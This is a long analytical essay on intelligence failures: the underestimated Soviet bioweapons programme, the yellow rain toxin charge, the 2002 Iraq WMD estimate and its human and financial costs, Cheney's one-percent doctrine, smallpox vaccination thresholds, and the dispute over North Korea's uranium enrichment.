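Smallpox is the clearest example. The United States stopped vaccinating the general public in 1972. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and the only US manufacturer of the vaccine stopped making it for general use in 1982. Ending production made sense unless somebody had turned the virus into a weapon. The government did not order a new vaccine until 2000, when it had roughly 15 million doses for a population of more than 280 million. It did not vaccinate a large group again until the campaign of 2002 to 2003.

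That leaves 18 years between the end of production and the new vaccine order. The underestimate can explain at most the first seven to ten, because Pasechnik defected seven years into the period and Alibek ten years into it. The other eight to eleven years passed after the defectors had told Western governments what they knew. Even the seven-year figure assumes that officials would have ordered vaccine promptly if the agencies had been right, and their conduct in the 1990s suggests that they would not have.

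The loss was probably smaller for anthrax, because the United States had licensed a vaccine in 1970 and gave it to about 150,000 troops during the 1991 Gulf War. A better estimate might have led the country to make more vaccine or to work harder on treatments for resistant strains.

The agencies had already warned in 1984 that American troops lacked adequate protective equipment, treatments and detectors for some of the genetically engineered agents the Soviet Union could develop. They also thought it would be extremely difficult to develop countermeasures against so many possible agents. A larger estimate would have made the warning more urgent, but nobody can say how much it would have improved protection.

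### The yellow rain charge

On 13 September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in South-East Asia. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying the toxins to its allies in Laos and Vietnam, who were fighting rebels in Laos and Cambodia. Many of the alleged victims were Hmong, a people from the Laotian highlands, some of whom had fought for the CIA during the Vietnam War.

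Hmong refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and left sticky spots on leaves and roofs. They said it caused vomiting, bleeding and often death. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) reports a count of 260 incidents and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos by the end of 1981, and another 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia.

The symptoms fitted no known chemical weapon. In July 1981 Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military intelligence, suggested that the cause was trichothecenes, poisons made by moulds that grow on grain. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota then reported finding them in leaves from Cambodia, and a chemist at Rutgers University later reported them in a sample that ABC News had obtained. In February 1982 the intelligence agencies conceded that they lacked scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly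 convincing".

By then a British government scientist had examined a sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Other laboratories found the same in every sample they examined, at least 100 in all. American officials responded that the Soviet Union had added the pollen so that the poison would lodge in victims' lungs, and Watson called it a "very clever, clever mixture". The officials treated evidence against a weapon as a sign of how advanced it was, as Team B had done when it found no trace of a new submarine detector.

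*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how this explanation failed. Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in South-East Asia and that no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. A factory-made weapon should have been far more uniform. The grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, concluded that the spots were bee faeces.

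In March 1984, Seeley, Matthew Meselson and a Thai bee expert saw bees drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more near Chiang Mai. The bees had left their nests in huge numbers and flew too high to be easily visible. Chinese villagers had seen similar showers in 1976. They also called them yellow rain, and some believed that aircraft had sprayed poison.

### The interviews and the laboratory tests

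Bees explain the yellow spots but not the deaths. Meselson and Robinson think refugees connected the showers with illnesses and injuries that had other causes, such as disease, explosions and smoke. The first American interviewers made this error hard to detect. In 1979 an Army team spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed or suffered an attack, which left out anyone who had been in the same village and seen nothing. The second question on the team's form was where the refugee had been when the attack happened.

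From November 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed people again and checked their stories against those of their neighbours. One man who had said he saw attacks admitted he had only heard about them. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly taken place, had never seen one. Between December 1983 and June 1984 the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical confirmation of any. The government never publicised these results.

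Other laboratories could not confirm the toxins. The U.S. Army's laboratory found none in 251 environmental samples, British scientists found none in about 70 samples, and Swedish scientists found none in about 50. The British and American tests included portions of the sample in which Minnesota had reported its highest concentration.

Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. They could cite a Navy researcher's finding that trichothecenes disappear from leaf surfaces within a week. But such rapid breakdown would also make the original results hard to explain, because the Minnesota laboratory received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack. The blood tests have a similar problem. In experiments on monkeys, Army scientists found that a blood test for the main breakdown product was useful only for the first six hours after exposure.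 Most refugees from Laos gave blood weeks after the events they described.

The results from control samples are just as damaging to the charge. In a 1983 paper, the Minnesota laboratory reported toxins in nearly 40% of the blood and urine samples from alleged victims. A 1987 military intelligence report found that the laboratory had also reported them in 24 of 146 control subjects (16%). The figures come from different sets of samples, but a rough comparison suggests that positive results were only about two and a half times as common among alleged victims. Contaminated equipment or mouldy food might explain that difference.

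### Who still defends the charge

The United States has never withdrawn the yellow rain charge. Watson and two other intelligence analysts who had worked on the case told Tucker, in interviews between 1996 and 2000, that they still believed it. The main scholarly defence, *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007), reviewed a large body of declassified evidence. It concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the use of chemical or biological weapons in South-East Asia and Afghanistan, though it could not reach a definitive judgement. This claim is broader than Haig's because it doesn't depend on trichothecenes.

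Defenders of the charge can point out that reports came from areas far apart and often matched the movements of Laotian and Vietnamese forces. Bees had also been producing these showers for centuries, but people reported poisoning only where communist governments were fighting rebels, and the number of reports fell sharply in 1983. Meselson answers that reports would also have fallen if they had depended on credulous interviewers. Frightened people under real air attack would be more likely than others to mistake a yellow shower for poison, which could explain why the reports followed the fighting.

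Nobody ever recovered a chemical munition, although more than half of the interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets, and this counts heavily against the charge. A retired CIA officer has written that he and his colleagues debriefed hundreds of Vietnamese soldiers between 1981 and 1983 and that none of the soldiers knew anything about such weapons. Alibek doubts that the Soviet Union could have made large amounts of these toxins without his knowledge, though he had no access to the chemical weapons programme. In 1991 Robert Gates, then the nominee to lead the CIA, conceded that the agency's allegation of Soviet chemical warfare in Afghanistan had been false.

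Haig's specific charge is therefore very unlikely to be true. Tucker leaves open the possibility that Vietnamese or Laotian forces used some unidentified chemical, which is harder to rule out, though there is little direct evidence for it. He cites a 1969 military memorandum describing four incidents in which North Vietnamese or Viet Cong forces appeared to have used unknown incapacitating agents against American troops.

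### Whether the estimates were wrong by a factor of ten

The intelligence scholar Davies (2004), in *'Cherrypicking' a fight with Saddam*, wrote that in the 1980s Britain and the United States "miscalculated" Soviet chemical and biological weapon holdings by about a factor of ten. He cited this as a precedent for the overestimate of Iraq's weapons, which implies that the Soviet estimates were also too high. But he gave no figures or source, and he did not separate chemical from biological weapons.

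The Federation of American Scientists reports that the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme was underestimated tenfold. That figure refers to the programme as a whole, not the quantity of weapons.

An overestimate is more plausible for chemical weapons. According to Zilinskas, Soviet deception convinced senior American officials that the Soviet Union was ahead in them, and Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense, expected it to use them even if NATO did not. A Soviet general later said that chemical weapons were secondary and meant only for retaliation, and that the stockpile was in the thousands of tons.

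Russia eventually declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, so a tenfold overestimate would have been around 400,000. But the CIA's *Soviet Chemical Warfare Agent Production Program* put production at only a few hundred tons a year. Even at 500 tons a year, that much would take 800 years to build, so analysts could have believed in such a stockpile only if they thought production had once been far higher. American officials probably did exaggerate the Soviet Union's readiness to use chemical weapons, but a tenfold overestimate of the stockpile remains unproven.

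The agencies nevertheless overestimated and underestimated the same adversary at the same time. They accepted weak evidence of toxin attacks while failing to find most of a very large weapons programme. The 1984 estimate correctly described the Soviet genetic research but also cited yellow rain as a real case of toxin use. A single threshold for evidence, whether high or low, cannot explain both errors, which suggests that the agencies' main problem was poor discrimination between real and false threats.

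### Whether the dispute weakened later accusations

Meselson and Robinson warn that a mishandled investigation damages the credibility of later ones, including those of real attacks. There is some evidence for this cry-wolf effect. When American officials said they had secret intelligence about yellow rain, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute answered in its 1986 yearbook that it would be wrong to pay attention to such statements. The evidence for the real Soviet programme was also secret, so anyone who followed this rule would have dismissed a true accusation along with the false one. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) point out in *Yellow Rain* that the American government kept repeating the yellow rain charge in its reports on Soviet treaty violations up to 1987, which gave people more reason to dismiss its accusations.

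The yellow rain charge probably had little effect on Soviet behaviour. According to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), Britain and the United States could not get Soviet leaders to admit to the biological weapons programme in 1990, even with a senior defector's testimony, and those leaders were debating how to keep up the cover-up. They would have had good reason to deny the truth even if nobody had ever mentioned yellow rain. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

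In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, claiming that it made an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The public evidence was one soil sample that no independent laboratory had confirmed. Tucker thinks officials had forgotten the lessons of yellow rain. The weakness of the sample could explain most of the disbelief that met the claim, so the episode is little evidence of whether the yellow rain dispute had made people more sceptical.

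Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, defends the decision to accuse the Soviet Union without proof. He told Tucker that intelligence is not a courtroom and that waiting for certainty would have endangered thousands of people. If a public protest does little harm and might stop a massacre, the formula sets a low threshold for making one. But Feith leaves out the credibility lost if the protest is wrong, which adds to the harm of a false alarm.

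Tucker argues that the standard of proof should depend on the action. A government could voice concern or request an inspection if a violation was more likely than not, but to impose sanctions it would need proof close to that required in a criminal trial. The first standard makes sense if a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad. If the second means 95% certainty, it makes sense if a false accusation is 19 times as bad. The missile estimators' insurance argument depended on the reverse ratio, with a missed threat as the worse error.

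## Iraq in 2002 and 2003: weapons that were not there

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, Britain and several allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles and no active programmes. The error is unusually well documented because the American and British governments later let official inquiries read their intelligence agencies' files.

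The agencies set out their views in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had requested it that September, during the debate about military action. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report, the agencies had never written an NIE devoted to these weapons programs and had last assessed them in full in December 2000.

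### What the agencies judged and what Iraq had

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of weapons experts and intelligence officers, searched suspected sites, studied captured documents and questioned senior Iraqi officials. The table compares the NIE with the group's findings in *Regime Strategic Intent*. The confidence levels come from the declassified text that Congressman Peter King (2003) reprinted in *Key Judgments*, and from the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President Bush appointed.

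| Subject | Judgement in October 2002 | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq ended the programme in 1991; no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably had 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | High that it had weapons | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
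| Biological | All key parts of the programme were active, and most were larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | High | Iraq apparently destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992 and had abandoned the programme by 1996 |
| Smallpox | "Chances are even" that it was part of the programme | None given | No evidence of stocks or of weapons research |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the United Nations range limit of 150 km, and Iraq might have a few dozen hidden Scud-type missiles | High that it had banned missiles | Iraq was building missiles that broke the limit; no evidence of hidden Scuds |

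The missiles that broke the range limit were almost the only thing the agencies got right. Three agencies dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the evidence showed at most a limited nuclear effort. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear expertise, agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but rejected the main evidence for it. The Air Force's intelligence director doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents, and thought their small size suggested they were for reconnaissance. The published judgements record no dissent on chemical and biological stocks.

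The confidence levels were hard to interpret. The entry rated "moderate" combined the claim that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon with the claim that it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009, although the agencies had much better grounds for the first. A "high" entry covered Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes together. A reader could therefore conclude that the agencies had either high or moderate confidence in their judgements about the nuclear programme.

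The agencies were closer to the truth about Saddam Hussein's ambitions. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he wanted to recreate his weapons once the United Nations lifted its sanctions. By 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, and it could have restarted a basic biological weapons programme within weeks or months. But the group found no sign that Iraq had decided to do either. The group also could not account for every old weapon. As many as 25 bombs once filled with biological agents may have escaped destruction, though their contents would probably have degraded.

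### How the miss of 1991 shaped the estimate

After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies learned that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had believed. The WMD Commission found that this discovery influenced their assessments throughout the following decade. In 2002, analysts worried that Iraq might soon surprise them in the same way again.

In Britain, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, also found a tendency for assessments "to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors". Past underestimates had a more lasting effect on analysts than past overestimates, although both deserved attention. The committee praised the British work on Iraq's nuclear capabilities, but thought the assessments of chemical and biological weapons leaned towards the worst case and used a different burden of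 proof.

The committee also explained how a worst-case estimate can come to be treated as fact. Military planners had to assume that Iraq might use chemical weapons, because sending troops into battle without protection would have been reckless. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes assessments for British ministers, usually labelled such estimates as worst cases when it first made them. Later assessments tended to repeat them without the label. Officials then compared Iraq's declarations with the inflated figures and judged them too low.

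Suppose Iraq once had 40 tonnes of a chemical and the worst-case estimate was 100. An honest declaration would leave 60 tonnes unexplained, and officials who had forgotten that the 100 was a worst-case estimate would suspect that Iraq was hiding them. Iraq had in fact given false and incomplete declarations in the early and mid-1990s, which made the suspicion more convincing.

Plague is an example of how long an old worry could last. Britain had weak intelligence in 1990 and 1991 that Iraq might have plague as a weapon, and the committee thought the government was right to take precautions. Little new intelligence arrived afterwards, and most of it was historical or unconvincing. British assessments still kept mentioning plague until March 2003, in wording that varied between "possibly" and "probably".

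According to the WMD Commission, US analysts began with the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding weapons, but over time it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts came to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons, and some explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. Several human sources did say before the war that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

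A failure to find weapons can be consistent with good concealment, but it should still make weapons seem somewhat less likely. An analyst might be 80% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. If the weapons exist, he expects a search to find nothing 60% of the time, because Iraq hides things well. If they don't, he expects it to find nothing 95% of the time, allowing for a few mistaken finds. One fruitless search should lower his estimate to about 72%, and four independent ones should lower it to about 39%. Real searches are not independent, since the same good hiding place may keep weapons from being found in all of them, so the estimate should fall more slowly, but it should still fall.

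United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and over the next months their results were mostly negative. The Committee of Privy Counsellors was surprised that neither ministers nor the British agencies re-evaluated the intelligence in early 2003.

### Bad evidence as well as a low threshold

In Iraq the agencies also misjudged how strong their evidence was, which is a failure of discrimination. The WMD Commission describes three important cases.

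In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in a conventional rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts called the rocket explanation a likely cover story. Army specialists encouraged this view by saying the tubes' manufacturing standards were too strict for rockets, but they did not know what standards the Iraqi rocket or comparable American ones required.

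The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. It found some contrary evidence, since Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war. The group attributed this inconsistency mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors.

In 2002 the agencies raised their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile from 10–100 tonnes to 100–500 tonnes, and judged that Iraq had made much of it in the past year. They relied mainly on satellite photographs of trucks moving to and from ammunition depots. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had grown. Some of the apparent increase in activity may therefore have come from taking more photographs. When imagery specialists re-examined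 the photographs after the war, they concluded that the trucks had probably been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

Nearly all the information about Iraq's supposed mobile germ factories came from an Iraqi refugee code-named Curveball, and analysts' high confidence that Iraq had a biological weapons programme depended heavily on him. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, but no American agency could question him properly until the CIA got direct access in March 2004. The CIA then concluded that he had invented his story. He had claimed to be at a production site in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers, but travel records showed that he was not in Iraq then. Satellite pictures from 2001 had already contradicted his account, but analysts had attributed the discrepancy to Iraqi deception.

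In these cases the agencies could have reduced false alarms without accepting more misses. They could have asked what the Iraqi rocket required, checked how often satellites were photographing the depots, and told readers that the claims about mobile factories depended on one unvetted source. The State Department's analysts reached a better nuclear judgement from much the same evidence. They noticed the very large number of tubes, the way Iraq tested them, and how little effort it made to keep the purchase secret.

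The fear of repeating 1991 also cannot explain the timing by itself. In 1997 the agencies said they had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and in December 2000 they still thought it had taken no major steps to do so. Throughout 2001 they saw no evidence of large-scale chemical production. If the earlier miss had simply lowered their threshold, the false alarm should have come sooner. It came after Curveball's reports, the tubes and the September 11 attacks, and while the American government was considering war.

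### Whether the estimate was reasonable

The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), argued that the agencies' basic conclusion about chemical and biological weapons was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Iraq had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for old stocks. An analyst who declared in 2002 that it had no weapons would have had little evidence. Betts thought the agencies' real fault was not making clear how little direct evidence they had. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, reached a similar view in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He found serious flaws in the analysis but thought better work would have made the agencies less certain, without necessarily leading them to the opposite conclusion.

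Other governments' views support this defence. The Committee of Privy Counsellors noted that many foreign agencies thought Iraq probably had, or could produce, chemical and biological weapons. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors, later wrote that his gut feeling had been that Iraq still had banned items. These opinions were not fully independent, because agencies share reports and everyone knew Iraq's history. But they do show that an intelligent person could believe Iraq had the weapons without wanting a war.

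The WMD Commission did not blame the agencies for their starting hypothesis, or for failing to discover decisions that only a few of Saddam's closest advisers knew about. But it thought they should have been "less wrong" and much more candid about what they did not know. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments, and all the analysts it interviewed denied that it had.

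Critics replied that poor methods could not explain the sudden change in 2002. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute in Washington, pointed out that the same managers and analysts had produced more cautious and accurate estimates from 1998 to 2001. It also objected that the commission had not questioned the president or the vice-president. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) had said, more carefully, that the shift "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence by policymakers.

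New evidence explains some of this shift, although the evidence was bad. The CIA began misreading the aluminium tubes in 2001 and did not need political pressure to do so. But the commission's report contains evidence that politics mattered in at least one case. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme yet still agreed that a programme existed. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a senior intelligence officer who said this position "made sense politically but not substantively". An analyst said the department did not want to deny, just before a war, that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. This casts doubt on the analysts' blanket denials of political pressure, at least for the nuclear judgement.

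Poor analysis and political influence could both have contributed to the error. In *Finding evidence*, Ritchie and Rogers write that intelligence agencies worked from false assumptions, and that senior officials, especially in the Defense Department, supplemented the government's usual procedures for gathering and analysing intelligence.

Betts and Jervis's defence is therefore stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones. On nuclear weapons, the government's own experts had good reasons to reject the main piece of evidence. On chemical weapons, a careful analyst might well have written that Iraq probably had some old stocks but that nobody had seen reliable evidence of new production.

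The public received an even more certain account. The classified NIE began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, and soon added, "We lack specific information on many key aspects". The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began by stating, without "We judge", that Iraq had continued its programmes, and its opening also left out the sentence about missing information. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks the words that the public version omitted.

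Even the president's doubts did not lead to a more careful estimate. Tracey recounts a White House briefing on 21 December 2002 at which President Bush was unimpressed by the evidence and asked whether it was the best the CIA had. George Tenet, the agency's director, assured him it was "a slam dunk case". It would have been more useful to tell Bush which claims rested on a single source and which ones other agencies disputed.

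### What the war cost

Estimates of deaths in Iraq vary widely, partly because they cover different periods and count different things. Iraq Body Count, which compiles reports of individual deaths, has recorded roughly 190,000 to 210,000 violent civilian deaths since the invasion. Brown University's Costs of War project estimated that about 281,000 to 315,000 people, including fighters, had died violently by March 2023. About 4,500 American and 179 British service personnel died.

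Household surveys can include deaths that nobody reported, but their results are much less precise. For roughly the first three years of the war, Gilbert Burnham and colleagues (2006) estimated about 601,000 violent deaths, while the Iraq Family Health Survey (2008) estimated 151,000. Amy Hagopian and colleagues (2013) estimated that by mid-2011, about 405,000 more people had died, including from illness, than would have been expected without the war. The uncertainty range was 48,000 to 751,000.

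In *Blood and Treasure*, a paper for the Costs of War project, Neta Crawford (2023) estimated that the United States had spent about $1.79 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria. With the expected cost of caring for veterans until 2050, the total was about $2.89 trillion. These figures include the later campaign against the Islamic State group in both countries but exclude Iraq's own economic losses.

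The war also changed the region. *Creating Refugees* (Vine et al., 2020) estimated that the fighting since 2003 had displaced 9.2 million Iraqis. Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq grew out of the insurgency that followed the invasion and later became Islamic State, which seized Mosul in 2014. Iran gained influence over Iraqi parties and militias, and the US Army's own 2019 history of the war judged that Iran appeared to be the only victor. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* had warned that the invasion might lead other governments to conclude that only nuclear weapons could protect them. The false alarm also made later warnings harder to believe.

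All of these figures are gross totals, with nothing subtracted for harm that would have occurred without the invasion. Saddam's government had killed very large numbers of Iraqis, and nobody knows how many more would have died under his rule or in a later struggle to replace him. The figures for the whole period also overstate what the invasion alone caused, because the Syrian civil war and decisions by Iraqi governments helped Islamic State to grow.

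### How much of the cost belongs to the estimate

An intelligence agency is responsible for the harm a war does only to the extent that a better estimate would have prevented or changed the war. The American and British governments seem not to have depended heavily on the NIE, because they were considering stronger action well before the agencies wrote it. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that the British government changed its policy in spring 2002 without any new development in the intelligence. In March of that year, British officials were already setting out the option of removing Saddam by force.

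American officials also had other reasons for war. The British ambassador in Washington wrote that they wanted most of the case to rest on "history and common-sense argument" (quoted in a War on the Rocks article on the British inquiry into the war). Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, called weapons of mass destruction "the one reason everyone could agree on" and said officials had chosen it for "bureaucratic reasons" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2004).

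Wolfowitz's remark can also support the opposite conclusion, because if the weapons were the only reason that everyone accepted, some officials might not have supported a war without it. Congress voted to authorise force within days of receiving the NIE. The British government had less freedom than the American one, because its officials had advised that regime change had no basis in international law. They thought an attack could be lawful only if Iraq had broken its disarmament obligations. Without a widespread belief in the weapons, Prime Minister Tony Blair would have found it much harder to take Britain into the war.

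No analyst at the time could have proved that Iraq was disarmed, so the fair comparison is with a more candid estimate. If such an estimate would have lowered the chance of war by 10 percentage points, the agencies' error accounts for an expected 28,000 to 32,000 violent deaths and about $290 billion, based on the Costs of War figures. If it would have lowered the chance by 50 points, those figures rise to 140,000 to 158,000 deaths and about $1.4 trillion. There is no good way to choose between these assumptions, but even someone who thinks the government had almost made up its mind should regard the error as very harmful, because a small change in the chance of so large a war has large expected consequences.

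### The one-percent doctrine

In November 2001, officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney answered that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as if it were a certainty.

This remark was about terrorists and a nuclear bomb, not Iraq, although Suskind argued that the same principle guided the administration's wider policy. It was one official's reported view of how the government should respond, and no intelligence agency adopted it as a rule for writing estimates.

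A 1% threshold means an error-cost ratio of 99, which was easy to defend in the case Cheney was discussing. A terrorist nuclear attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people, while questioning the scientists and pressing Pakistan to detain them would do little harm by comparison, so a ratio of 99 might even be too low.

The same threshold would justify starting a war only under very different assumptions. If a mistaken invasion leads to 281,000 to 315,000 deaths, a miss would have to do harm equivalent to about 28 to 31 million deaths to be 99 times as bad. Iraq could not plausibly have caused that much harm with the chemical and biological weapons the agencies described, or with the one or two nuclear weapons it might have built by the end of the decade. An invasion would also have prevented only some of the expected harm, because Saddam might never have used the weapons. Under the threshold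 formula, this raises the threshold further.

Officials in 2002 did not know what the war would cost, so judging their reasoning only by the outcome would be unfair. The White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, suggested at the end of that year that it might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, and counting only money, a miss would have had to cost about $5 trillion to $6 trillion to justify a 1% threshold. A large attack on an American city might have done that much damage. A very low threshold seemed justified in large part because officials underestimated the cost of a false alarm. If Garthoff is right, the estimators of Soviet missiles had made the same mistake.

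The invasion does not show that the administration used a 1% threshold, because its officials said they were nearly certain that Iraq had weapons. A government that goes to war when it thinks the probability is 90% shows only that it considers a miss at least one-ninth as bad as a false alarm. Almost anyone who might order such a war would agree with that. The error in the probability therefore explains this decision better than any extreme weight on missed threats.

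Cheney's principle also did not require the agencies to be accurate, since a 1% chance of a threat would lead to the same response as a 99% chance. The Carnegie Endowment, by contrast, concluded from Iraq that a government needs accurate information if it is going to attack before a threat is imminent, and that three of the world's best intelligence services had been unable to provide it.

### The smallpox vaccinations

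The United States also took a much cheaper precaution. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 military personnel and, in its first civilian stage, a similar number of health workers against smallpox. One reason was that the agencies saw even odds that Iraq had included smallpox in its weapons programme. Other reasons were the September 11 attacks, the anthrax letters of 2001 and fears about old Soviet stocks. Bush said he had no information that an attack was imminent.

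The armed forces vaccinated about 450,000 people by the end of May 2003. The civilian campaign reached only about 38,000 by the end of October, less than 8% of its initial target. Many hospitals and health workers doubted that the threat justified the vaccine's risks, and reports in the spring of heart problems after vaccination discouraged others.

Doctors knew the vaccine could cause serious reactions but had not expected so many heart complications. John Grabenstein and William Winkenwerder (2003) reported 37 cases of inflammation of the heart or its lining among the military personnel. Christine Casey and colleagues (2005) counted 21 such cases among the civilians, along with 10 heart attacks or episodes of angina. Three civilians died after vaccination, though the timing alone does not prove the vaccine killed them.

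Samuel Bozzette and colleagues had worked out decision thresholds for this campaign in *A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (2003) by comparing the deaths the vaccine would cause with those it would prevent under different attacks. For an attack inside a single building, vaccinating health workers in advance would save lives on balance only if the attack's probability exceeded 22%. For a very large attack through airports, the threshold was 0.2%. These thresholds imply error-cost ratios of about 3.5 and 499. The threshold for vaccinating the whole public would be much higher, because far more people would face the vaccine's risks and most of them would be less exposed to smallpox than health workers.

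The NIE gave even odds that Iraq's programme included smallpox, but this model needed the probability of an attack. An attack also required Iraq to have a usable weapon and decide to use it, or another group to obtain the virus. For example, if having a usable weapon and deciding to use it each had a 10% chance, the 50% estimate would imply a 0.5% chance of an attack from Iraq. That would have justified vaccinating health workers against the airport attack but not against the smaller one. Vaccinating them could therefore have been sensible even though Iraq turned out to have no smallpox weapon.

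## Warnings after Iraq: North Korea, Syria and Ukraine

After American-led teams found no weapons in Iraq, governments and voters had good reason to doubt the next American warning. But Iraq didn't necessarily cause the disbelief that met later warnings, since people also reject warnings when the evidence is weak. Others believe a warning but oppose the response. Better evidence of Iraq's influence would be a record of people citing Iraq when they decided how to respond to a warning that turned out to be at least partly true.

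### North Korea's uranium

In 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. Under it, North Korea froze the reactor and other facilities it could use to make plutonium for bombs. In return the United States sent it heavy fuel oil and promised to arrange two power reactors. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium, which would give it another route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans had admitted this, but North Korea denied having admitted it.

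According to KPBS's *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea* (2007), the CIA went further that November and claimed that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for at least two bombs a year. The CIA expected the plant to be running by mid-decade, as the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis noted on his blog, Arms Control Wonk (2007).

The United States stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled international inspectors, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its plutonium work. It extracted enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs from about 8,000 used fuel rods that it had kept in storage under the deal, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. The dispute over enrichment was the critical factor in the deal's collapse, according to the Arms Control Association's *NK Continues Denial of Enrichment Program*.

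In February 2007 Joseph DeTrani, the senior American intelligence official for North Korea, gave a Senate committee a more cautious assessment. He said the agencies had had high confidence that North Korea was buying what it needed for a production-scale programme. They still believed the programme existed, but only "at the mid-confidence level" (KPBS, 2007). The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported later that year that officials did not know where the programme was and had become less sure of its scope.

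Many people took DeTrani's testimony as a retreat. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Flawed' US intel boosts North Korea's nuclear program?* cited experts who suspected the original intelligence had been wrong. In *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*, Senator Jack Reed said the administration's decision appeared to have produced a "fourfold increase" in North Korea's nuclear weapons. He wondered whether officials had confused the country's ambitions with its accomplishments. DeTrani then said in a statement, reported in Space War's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program*, that every agency had at least moderate confidence that the uranium enrichment effort was continuing.

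In November 2010 North Korea showed a new enrichment plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. His *What I Found in North Korea* (2010) describes 2,000 centrifuges and an ultramodern control room. He had expected a "couple of dozen" centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant*. The 2002 warning was right about North Korea's aims, but the plant Hecker saw had only recently been completed, several years after the date the CIA had given. Nobody has shown publicly that North Korea was building a plant in 2002. By 2010 even a well-informed outsider like Hecker was making the opposite error and underestimating the programme.

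The American response in 2002 did more harm than the errors in the estimate. In response to a uranium programme that was years from producing a bomb, the United States abandoned a deal that was holding back a plutonium programme that could produce several within months. The threshold formula assumes that acting on a true warning prevents harm. Here the response failed to stop the enrichment and removed the limits on the plutonium programme, so it would have been a mistake even if officials had been certain that the warning was true.

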